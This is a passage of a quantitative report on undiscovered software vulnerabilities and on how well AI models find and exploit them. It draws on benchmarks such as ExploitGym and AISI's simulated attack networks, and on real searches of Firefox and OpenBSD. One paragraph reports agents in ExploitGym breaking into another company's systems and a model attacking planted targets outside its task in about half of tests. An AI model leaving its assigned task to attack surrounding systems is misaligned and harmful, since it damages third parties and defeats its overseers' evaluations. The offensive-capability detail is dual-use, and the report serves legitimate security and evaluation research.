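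### How fast people found flaws in the past

If a program were running out of undiscovered flaws, people should find fewer each year. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for such a decline in the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. He began with 1,678 vulnerabilities in the programs that had the most entries, then picked four releases with little overlap: Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39).

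Rescorla fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the rate of discovery for each of the four, and neither showed a significant fall in any of them. Another test suggested a decline, but only at the end of each series, where the data were least reliable. He also grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared in released software. For the years 1997 to 2000, the rate of discovery clearly declined only for flaws from 1999.

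Rescorla concluded only that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, not that the rate was constant. He had so few flaws per quarter that random variation could easily hide a moderate fall. The index often omitted affected versions, and his data ended before some flaws had time to surface. A more basic problem is that nobody recorded how many people were searching. In the search model, a steady rate could result from a large supply of flaws and steady effort, or from a shrinking supply and rising effort. Rescorla suggests that some programs drew more searchers as they became more widely used.

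Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD through 15 versions over seven and a half years. Code that existed before their study began accounted for 62% of the reported vulnerabilities. People reported fewer flaws in that code over time, but the decline was slow, and half of the reported flaws in it took at least 2.6 years to surface. OpenBSD's developers were unusually careful, so most software probably improves more slowly. Reports could also have fallen because people lost interest in the old code.

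Rescorla cites work by Chou and colleagues, who found that bugs remained in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for 1.8 years on average. That figure covers all bugs, and many ordinary bugs are noticed because something fails, whereas a vulnerability can go unnoticed until someone looks for it. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated that vulnerabilities in large open-source projects last more than four years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years in Chromium, the project behind Google Chrome, to about seven in OpenSSL.

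All these averages leave out the flaws that nobody has found yet, which may be older still. A flaw may survive for a long time because it is hard to see (a low qᵢ) or because few people have looked (a low n). Cheap AI searches raise n everywhere at once, so they would quickly expose flaws that few people had looked for, but would leave many of the hard-to-see ones undiscovered.

### How often two people find the same flaw

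*Rediscovery*, when two or more parties independently find the same vulnerability, gives another clue about how many undiscovered flaws there are. If hunters picked at random from an enormous stock of equally hidden flaws, they would almost never pick the same one. Frequent rediscovery suggests that the stock within their reach is small, or that they all look in the same places. Rediscovery also matters to anyone keeping a flaw secret, because the secret loses most of its value once another finder reports the flaw and the developers publish a fix.

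Early estimates relied on small samples. Ozment found 14 rediscovered flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins, or 7.69% of the total. Two studies from 2017 reached very different results. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, examined 207 zero-day exploits from a private group that develops them. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery, and outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws per year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, studied about 4,300 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL and estimated that 15–20% are rediscovered within a year.

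Neither sample represents software in general. A group that relies on secret exploits has reason to keep the flaws it expects others to miss, which lowers RAND's rate. Ablon and Bogart could also count only public disclosures, so a flaw that a foreign agency had found and kept secret still counted as undiscovered by others. Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records of bug reports for some of the most heavily searched programs. Many hunters there use the same tools and compete for the same rewards, so they find the same flaws more often than attackers searching obscure software would. It is also hard to be sure that two reports were independent.

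Both rates may be about right for the flaws they cover. In the search model, a sample of easy-to-find flaws has a higher rediscovery rate than a sample of hard-to-find ones, even if both samples come from the same program.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) draws on much more data, with 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. It counts a report as a rediscovery if a different person had already reported the same flaw. Stable releases are the versions ordinary users run, while development releases go mostly to testers.

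| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that someone rediscovered | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days until a fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Stable Chromium had more than six times as many outside reporters as the development releases, and its flaws stayed open almost seven times as long, yet its rediscovery rate was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues infer that flaws in stable releases are harder to find, because developers and testers have already removed many easy ones. The Firefox evidence is less clear, because flaws in its development releases had a higher rediscovery rate with fewer reporters, but also stayed open longer than those in stable releases.

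These percentages understate how often a flaw that stayed secret would be rediscovered, because a flaw can't be rediscovered once it is fixed. Atefi and colleagues therefore also estimated the chance of rediscovery for unfixed flaws. On day t after the first report, the chance that someone would report a Chromium flaw again was about 0.01 × t^(−0.70), or 1% on the first day and 0.1% on the thirtieth. Extending this 100-day curve to a year and adding up the daily chances gives about 17%, which is close to the estimate by Herr, Schneier and Morris. The agreement could be luck, because the coefficient has only one significant digit and the total could therefore lie anywhere between about 8% and 25%. The total also counts some flaws more than once, because several people rediscovered them.

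The day-to-day fall in the chance of rediscovery is more informative than the total, because it suggests that some flaws are easier to find than others. If every flaw were equally hard to find, the chance would stay the same. With a mixture, other hunters soon find the easy flaws again and the hard ones remain. Atefi and colleagues conclude that there is a limited pool of quickly discoverable flaws, while others may stay hidden for a long time. They could not measure how often attackers find the same flaws as honest hunters, because they could identify only 37 Chromium and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used.

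AI may make rediscovery more common, since many people can run the same model on the same code. In 2026 several teams found the same flaws in nginx and PHP. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company searched more than fifty of its own code repositories with Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. Other leading models, run with the same supporting software, found "a fair number" of the same bugs. A month later, Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reported that different models each find a different share of the bugs in the same target. Cloudflare gives no percentages in either post. Different models evidently find some of the same bugs but not all of them, so a defender who searches with one model will catch some of what an attacker using a different model would find and miss the rest.

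### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Overlap between two searches can also give an estimate of the total. Ecologists use the method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. Someone catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 100 contains 10 marked fish. The first catch therefore probably included about a tenth of all the fish, so the lake holds about 1,000. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish and share m, the estimate is

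**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

Forescout's AI search provides suitable numbers. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* reports that researchers used Claude models to examine ten *TCP/IP stacks*, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. They confirmed 99 vulnerabilities. For comparison they had a list of 82 known ones, and 33 were in both sets. The estimate is

**N = 82 × 99 / 33 = 246**

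The two sets together contain 148 different flaws, which would leave about 98 that neither search found. Chance alone makes the estimated total of about 246 uncertain by about 50 in either direction. By this estimate, the AI search found about 40% of all the flaws and the earlier research found about a third.

The formula is valid only if both searches covered the same code, which is doubtful here because earlier research had examined only seven of the ten stacks. The list of 82 known flaws isn't simply the full result of Forescout's previous investigation, *Project Memoria*, which found 97 flaws in 14 stacks. If all 82 are in the seven stacks examined earlier, the AI's finds in the other three don't belong in the calculation. If the AI's 99 finds were spread evenly across the ten stacks, about 69 would be in those seven, and the estimate for the seven would fall to about 171. In the extreme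 case, all 66 new flaws are in the other three stacks. The formula would then give 82 for the seven, which would leave no undiscovered flaws in them. The estimate of 246 holds only if the known flaws come from all ten stacks, and Help Net Security gives no breakdown by stack to check this.

The searches should also cover the same versions, since nobody can rediscover a flaw in a version where developers have already fixed it. Forescout reported only 54 of the 66 new flaws to developers, because it believed only those still affected the latest versions. It therefore probably searched some old copies, as this comparison requires.

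Developers also sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. Forescout's *Project Memoria lookback report* describes this "silent patching" as common. A flaw that looks new may therefore be one that a developer had already found. Counting such a flaw as known raises both n₁ and m by one, which lowers the estimate slightly.

Spring rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing results because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from one vulnerability or two, and because the searches aren't statistically independent. The first problem is smaller for Forescout's findings, since Forescout removed duplicates and confirmed them, but the searches still aren't independent.

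One reason is that some flaws are easy for everyone to find. The fish formula assumes that each fish is equally likely to end up in the second net. If some fish swim into every net, the two catches overlap heavily and the formula underestimates the number of fish in the lake. Suppose the ten stacks contain 100 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones (invented numbers). Earlier researchers find 55% of the easy flaws and 2.7% of the hard ones, while the AI finds 60% of the easy flaws and 3.9% of the hard ones.

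| Invented example | Flaws that exist | Earlier research finds | AI search finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 100 | 55 | 60 | 33 |
| Hard flaws | 1,000 | 27 | 39 | 1 |
| Total | 1,100 | 82 | 99 | 34 |

The totals almost match Forescout's, and the formula gives an estimate of about 239 flaws, but the true number is 1,100. Capture-recapture mostly detects flaws that are easy to find, and nearly the same three counts could result whether there are a few hundred flaws or many thousands.

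The other reason is that Forescout's researchers used records of past investigations to write 32 rules that helped the AI spot suspicious code. The AI was therefore more likely to find flaws resembling the known ones, which again raises the overlap and lowers the estimate.

Differences between the searches could instead make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. This would happen if earlier researchers found many flaws of the kinds that Forescout's AI tends to miss. The system did best on memory errors and worse on faults of logic or design, such as predictable numbers that should be random. The shared rules and the easy flaws probably matter more, so if the two sets do cover the same code, 246 is more likely to be too low than too high.

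## Controlled tests of AI systems at finding and exploiting flaws

Unlike estimates of how many flaws remain, controlled tests show what an AI system can do with a flaw, because the testers choose the target, set the limits and decide in advance what counts as success. News reports often use "hacking" for four different tasks, which makes the results easy to misread.

In the online bookshop example, *reproduction* means reading a description of a known flaw in the shop's software and producing an input that triggers it. *Discovery* means finding the flaw without a description. *Exploitation* means turning an input that only crashes the software into one that runs the attacker's commands. A *multi-step attack* begins on one machine in a company's network and ends at something valuable on another, such as payment records. Discovery tests measure p₂ and exploitation tests measure p₃. An attacker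 who can only reproduce a flaw can often do no more than crash the software.

### Reproducing a described flaw

In one of the first widely quoted studies, from 2024, Fang and colleagues gave agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 descriptions of 15 public flaws (cited in Shaikh, 2026, *FORGE*). The agents exploited 13 of them (87%). Because the sample was so small, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 60% and 98%.

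CyberGym tests AI agents on 1,507 flaws in open-source programs, mostly memory errors that Google's fuzzing service found. An agent passes if its input triggers the flaw, even if it gains no control over the program. The website Tech Jacks Solutions lists Anthropic's own results as 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, which had one attempt at each of the 1,507 flaws. The website warns against comparing the Mythos Preview score with those in the original CyberGym paper, which cover only 300 flaws. The newsletter CyberMaterial gives 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Outsiders can't easily check the top scores. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper on training open models for security work, repeats the developers' figures because its team had no access to either company's model.

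CVE-GENIE covers a wider mix of software, with 841 flaws in 22 programming languages. Its agents must download the affected project, get it running on a virtual machine and retrieve a "flag", a secret that proves the exploit worked. Shaikh reports that the agents reproduced 51% of the flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. Set-up failed in 110 cases, another 198 runs hit the time or cost limit, and 52 ended in other errors of the virtual machine or the AI model. Together these make up almost nine tenths of the failures, so the 51% depends heavily on how well the agents install software and on the time and cost limits.

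Shaikh's own system, FORGE, writes a small new application around the vulnerable package and attacks that instead of the original project. In a test on 603 of the CVE-GENIE flaws, it triggered 409 (67.8%) at $1.50 each. Of the 194 failures, 179 occurred because FORGE couldn't build a working application. Once it had one, it triggered the flaw in 409 of 424 cases, though that rate is inflated because FORGE deliberately builds applications that display their errors and run without a sandbox. The test also left out flaws that corrupt memory in C and C++ programs. Within this sample, success stayed near 68% whatever the flaw's severity score.

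Set-up problems affect attackers less than they affect these tests, because the bookshop's server is already running. But an attacker who can't build a private copy has to practise on the real server, where the owner may notice failed attempts.

### Finding a flaw without a description

A fair test of discovery needs flaws that the model can't have read about. One solution is to plant artificial flaws in real programs, as the US defence research agency DARPA did for its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The organisers know how many planted flaws there are to find, but an artificial flaw may be easier to spot than one that has escaped reviewers for years.

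ZeroDayBench tests whether agents can find and fix 22 new flaws. According to Shaikh, even the best models managed only a fraction of them. Because the task includes repair, which an attacker doesn't need to do, a low score doesn't necessarily mean the models failed to find the flaws.

Other tests use current software and leave the agent to find its own way in. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, ran one called FrontierCyber with OpenAI and describes it in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Each of its 226 challenges sets a goal on real software or hardware. Some require a new flaw, while others can be solved with a known one. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded on 63% of the challenges that Irregular had rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, so the ratings were only a rough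 guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any of the seven "elite" challenges.

The most relevant finding for servers was a memory corruption flaw in a widely used open-source database. Astra built an exploit that runs commands with the database server's privileges, and it worked on several release lines, including the latest. An attacker would need network access to the database, which careful owners don't allow from the open internet.

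OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a test of 22 components similar to those in OpenAI's own systems, such as programs that parse files. All but one of the challenges involved a zero-day. Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on 1.

OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They gave it the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints about where to look. In the browser, Astra found several unknown flaws and had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. Attacking the operating system took less than 12 hours in total.

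The case for software diversity depends on attackers having to redo work for each variant. Here an AI agent did that adaptation in 12 hours without human help, on a harder target than the original. However, a single case can't establish a success rate, and the agent had a private copy to experiment on.

Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The two findings may be compatible, because OpenAI's experts allowed more than a day and dozens of helpers, and the testers may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI is withholding the product names until the makers have fixed the flaws, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the findings conflict. OpenAI's browser attack needs someone to open a malicious page, and its operating system attack starts from an account on the machine, so neither would break into a web server from outside.

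### Turning a flaw into an exploit

The most detailed measurements of p₃ come from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a test with 898 tasks drawn from real flaws that developers had already fixed. Of these tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs and libraries, such as OpenSSL. Another 185 concern V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome, and 193 concern the Linux kernel.

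The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret that it can reach only through unauthorised code execution. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

Wang and colleagues first tested with standard defences switched off, then repeated each successful task with defences on, including address randomisation. The table gives the count without defences before each arrow and the count with them after it.

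| Model | All 898 tasks | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 → 45 | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 → 21 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 → 3 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

Three other models exploited between 4 and 12 flaws each without defences and none with them. The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's.

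Many of ExploitGym's flaws in ordinary programs come from CyberGym, so comparing the two tests shows how much harder it is to exploit a flaw than to trigger it. Mythos Preview triggered 83% of CyberGym's flaws. In ExploitGym, it turned 21% of the flaws in ordinary programs into exploits without defences and 5% with them. Part of the gap may be permanent, because some of these flaws probably can't be exploited by anyone, and Wang and colleagues don't know how many.

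Most of the successes were on ordinary programs, but so were most of the tasks. Without defences, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 21% of tasks in both ordinary programs and V8, and on 6% in the kernel. GPT-5.5's rates were closer together, at 14% for ordinary programs, 15% for V8 and 11% for the kernel. Wang and colleagues say the kernel is difficult because other processes keep changing its memory layout, many of its flaws depend on exact timing, each build behaves differently, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong. For a server, the results on ordinary programs matter most, because an attacker on the network reaches those programs first. The kernel tasks start from a program already running on the machine, so they measure what an attacker could do after getting in.

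Part of the skill was judging whether a flaw could be exploited at all. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had concluded that it couldn't. GPT-5.4 worked on one V8 flaw whose trigger crashed only a special version for developers and produced a harmless error message in the ordinary version. It found another way to trigger the flaw and eventually ran its own commands with the defences off. The exploit failed when they were turned back on.

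Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests, and an agent built on a Claude model was the only judge of the results. In a comparison with human experts, that judge made two errors in 58 cases, both times crediting an exploit that used a different flaw from the given one, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high. However, an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. If every retrieved secret counts, Mythos Preview succeeded on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210, about a quarter of the total. When an agent used a different flaw, it had usually noticed a more useful one close to the given flaw. In rarer cases, it gave up on the given flaw and searched the program for others.

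The two-hour limit holds the strongest models back. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits without a clear plateau, while Claude Opus 4.6 stalled at about 15 within the first half hour. All models and time limits together covered 239 flaws. Money was a smaller obstacle, since GPT-5.5 averaged $34.55 per task, or about $260 per working exploit including the failures.

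Newer models have scored higher. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 42.4% for Astra, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for the best Claude model. These scores aren't comparable with Mythos Preview's 17% (157 out of 898), because they come from a revised test with 869 tasks in which agents can't download extra software, and OpenAI ran its own models without the usual six-hour limit. OpenAI doesn't separate the results by whether the defences were on, so it is unknown how many of Astra's exploits would work against them.

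Some cheaper models now have some of this ability. Forescout tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 93% of models failed Forescout's exploit development tasks in 2025, but half could build working exploits on their own in 2026. These tasks may well be easier than ExploitGym's, since most models solved almost none of those.

### Attacks with many steps

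A model that does well on single tasks may still fail at a long attack. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level hacking puzzles set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which no model could complete before April 2025. To test longer attacks, AISI built "The Last Ones", a *cyber range*, which is a simulated network that agents may attack.

The agent has to explore a company's network, steal logins, move from machine to machine and copy data from a protected database. AISI groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones so that partial progress counts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a run may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A human expert would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

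In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI reported that a newer version of the model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

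Ten attempts are few. A result of 6 out of 10 fits a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the new version may be less of an improvement than it seems. Small gains per step also add up over a long attack. If an agent passes each of 32 steps with probability r, independently of the others, it completes all of them with probability

**P(complete attack) = r³²**

A success rate of 30% then corresponds to r = 96.3%, and 60% to r = 98.4%, so raising reliability per step by about two percentage points doubles the share of attacks that are completed. The same arithmetic also helps defenders, because a measure that blocks a few percent of attempts at every step would halve the success rate.

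AISI notes that its ranges, including The Last Ones, had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent did not need to avoid detection. The builders of The Last Ones also arranged its flaws in a chain, which guaranteed that a route existed, and the agent started with access to the network. A real attacker has to get that access first and may find no complete route. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI concluded in May 2026 that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended company networks.

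AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated protection software on the machines. AISI did not deliberately build an attack route into the network. The agent starts without a login and has to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research department's Windows systems.

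In results published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, a figure that may refer to a single fast run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

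Zero Energy still had no human defenders. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored logins, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router also let the agents disguise their messages as internal traffic and skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. AISI had not intended this shortcut, which made the test easier, but real networks contain such mistakes too. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one, but cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

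Irregular's results show the same gap. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at Irregular's short network attack tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On longer attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from Sol's 27%. But on evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Evasion mainly affects p₆, the chance that nothing blocks the attack, so by this measure the newer model made almost no progress on p₆.

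### From the test to a live server

Tests may overstate or understate how well an AI system would attack a live server. Which of these happens often depends on whether the attacker uses an n-day (a publicly known flaw) or needs a new one.

The way researchers choose targets mostly raises scores. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues started with 403 candidate flaws in V8 and kept the 185 that they could trigger in their own set-up. Every agent therefore faced a program that contained the flaw and had the right version and settings, so p₁ and p₄ were both 1. An attacker who looks at the bookshop from outside may not know which version it runs. Including flaws that nobody can exploit lowers scores, because even a perfect attacker would fail on them.

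*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that hints raised agents' success rates on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications. Agents that could only interact with the running application exploited 10% of the flaws within five attempts. An agent that also had the source code, the type of weakness and its location exploited 17.5%. Dividing the work among several specialised agents with the same information raised the rate to 30%. Results obtained with hints therefore overstate an attacker's chances against the bookshop's private code. For an n-day in nginx, the hints are realistic, because the code, the advisory and the fix are all public. ExploitGym does not provide the fix, so its results may underestimate how often attackers succeed with n-days.

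CVE-Bench also shows how quickly results go out of date and how hard they are to compare. Shaikh cites a best score of 13% from an earlier study, Sajadi and colleagues reached 30%, and by September 2026 OpenAI had dropped the test because it had become too easy for its models. The three used different models, hints and budgets. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that the papers' evaluation methods often can't be compared.

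A test's flaws may also appear in a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test with 41 known V8 flaws, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits. Memory explains only part of the drop from 100%, because the old test gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, while the new one counts only code execution and includes flaws that may not allow it. *Ulysses* (2026) likewise tests models on web application flaws disclosed after their training. A score that relies on memory overstates a model's ability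 to exploit zero-days, but it is about right for an old flaw on a neglected server, because the attacker's model was trained on the same advisories.

Agents sometimes cheat by attacking the test itself. In July, agents running ExploitGym broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while the launch announcement two days later gives 48%. Both report that Astra never did. Undetected cheating makes a model look better at exploiting the given flaw than it is. But a real attacker would want an agent to leave a hard problem for an easier way in, so a score that counts only exploits of the given flaw can underestimate the danger to a live server.

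Most of these tests ran without the developers' safeguards. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any ExploitGym task. The published scores therefore overstate what someone with an ordinary account could do, unless they get round the filters. Attackers can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. AISI found in 2025 that such models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber tests, and it has since measured smaller gaps. It doesn't know whether open-weight models will catch up with the latest jump in ability.

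Repeated attempts also raise scores, but less than one might expect. In a test of analysing programs without their source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. It would have solved 96% within four if each attempt had the same independent chance on every task, so it evidently kept failing on the same hard tasks. Failed attempts also matter less in a laboratory, where an ExploitGym agent can reset its target after a crash. Some of the exploits that beat address randomisation repeatedly guessed part of an address. Such guessing is easy to notice on a single live server, so scores that include these exploits overstate what a spy could do against one target. A criminal who will take any victim can spread the guesses over thousands of servers, so that each owner sees only a crash or two.

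## What AI searches of real code have found

Unlike the programs used in controlled tests, real code is not known in advance to contain a flaw, and nobody can say afterwards how many flaws a search missed. The search produces a list of suspected flaws, often a long one, and most of the work is checking which are real.

### How a search works

Mandiant, a security consultancy that Google owns, published the design of its own search system in Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026). The system is a *harness*, ordinary software that decides which AI agent runs when and which code it gets. If Mandiant searched the online bookshop's code, the harness would go through these stages:

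1. Map the code. An agent works out what the program does and which folders to skip, such as tests. Other agents study logins, permissions and page addresses. The result is a *threat model*, a description of who can reach what. Anyone can search for books, only logged-in customers can open invoices, and only the owner can change prices. A consultant checks this description before the search continues.
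2. Find where outside input enters. Agents running on a small, cheap model read every relevant file and list the entry points, such as the search box and the invoice page.
3. Gather context. For each entry point, an agent collects related code from other files, such as the function that checks whether a customer has logged in.
4. Form hypotheses. One agent checks who can use the entry point, and might notice that the invoice page never compares the customer with the invoice. Another follows a visitor's text through the program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command.
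5. Challenge the hypotheses. Several agents judge each one, on a setting that makes their answers vary. A further agent reads the verdicts and confirms or dismisses the hypothesis.
6. Remove duplicates and rank what remains by risk.
7. Confirm by hand. A consultant carries out the attack on the running program and discards any finding that fails.

In Mandiant's design, nobody runs the program until the last stage, a step that other harnesses automate. Palo Alto Networks' system, NOVA, writes a working demonstration of each suspected flaw and replays it in a clean copy of the software, according to Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*. Microsoft's harness, MDASH, has one group of agents argue for and against each finding, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pits more than 100 AI agents against each other* (2026). MDASH then merges duplicates, and other agents try to trigger the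 flaw.

Running the program makes a crash easy to recognise, but other flaws can be harder to confirm. If the bookshop displays an invoice, for example, the harness can't determine whether anything went wrong without information about whose invoice it is. Confirming flaws like that requires a correct threat model from the first stage.

A harness relies heavily on knowledge that people have written down in advance. Mandiant's consultants supply rules for each type of software, programming language and kind of vulnerability. They also test every major version of the harness on programs they wrote with deliberate flaws, because an AI model may have memorised the answers to public tests.

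During an investigation into stolen company code, Mandiant's AI harness found more than 100 critical vulnerabilities in two days. Speed mattered because the thief could have run a similar search on the same code. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that in ten months the harness produced tens of thousands of findings but only 12 CVEs, with another dozen in preparation. The CVE count is low partly because Mandiant mostly examines clients' private code, where flaws normally get no CVE.

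### Firefox and OpenBSD

In July 2025, Joyce (2025) announced progress in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* with Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws in code. OpenAI followed with its own agent, Aardvark, later that year. The large published counts of flaws came in 2026, and one of the first was for the web browser Firefox.

New flaws in Firefox are hard to find because people have searched its code for decades and its maker, Mozilla, pays for reports of them. Early in 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to examine about 6,000 Firefox source files. Aggarwal and Singh write in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* that the search took two weeks and led to 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 of them as CVEs, 14 of high severity. Anthropic said those 14 were equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed in 2025.

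Mozilla then found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 using a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148.

If Firefox had been running out of flaws, the second search should have found fewer than the first. Aggarwal and Singh, who work for HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for flaw hunters, give a formula for this situation. Two equally thorough hunts find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and developers fix the first batch before the second hunt begins. The estimated number at the start is

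**N₀ = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)**

Catches of 80 and 60 give an estimated total of 320, but Firefox's counts of 22 and 271 give an impossible total of about minus 2. The two searches evidently weren't equal. The second used a better model and perhaps more computation, so the first count of 22 reflected what Opus 4.6 could find more than how many flaws Firefox had.

Aggarwal and Singh conclude that flaws were "always dense" and that earlier tools could not reach them. Their numerical argument uses invented catches of 800 and 720, so it illustrates the claim but doesn't support it. The Firefox counts are better evidence, but they show only that a heavily searched program still held hundreds of flaws that a new method could find, not how many remain.

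In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. Unit 42's findings give him some support, since nearly every leading or open-weight model it tried could find real vulnerabilities. One model could still find many more than another, though, and nobody has published a comparison of models on Firefox with equal effort for each.

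Mythos Preview's lead is clearer in exploiting flaws that have already been found. Aggarwal and Singh describe a test on flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, a Wall Street Journal report, reports that an earlier Claude exploit for Firefox worked in a test version of the browser, but that other defences in the real one would have stopped it.

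The same report describes a search of OpenBSD, the security-focused operating system in which Ozment and Schechter had seen reported flaws decline slowly. Mythos Preview took two days and about $20,000 of computing to find a fault from 1998 that could crash the system, along with several dozen other issues. Niels Provos, the programmer responsible for the fault, guessed that most hackers would never have looked at such old code because they would have assumed others had already checked it. If he is right, the fault survived because few people searched there, and it may not have been especially hard to find.

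That explanation works less well for programs that Google fuzzes continuously. Anthropic ran both models on about a thousand of those. Aggarwal and Singh report that Opus 4.6 caused roughly 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Years of fuzzing had therefore missed many flaws, although only a small fraction of those Mythos Preview found gave it control.

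### Searches across thousands of projects

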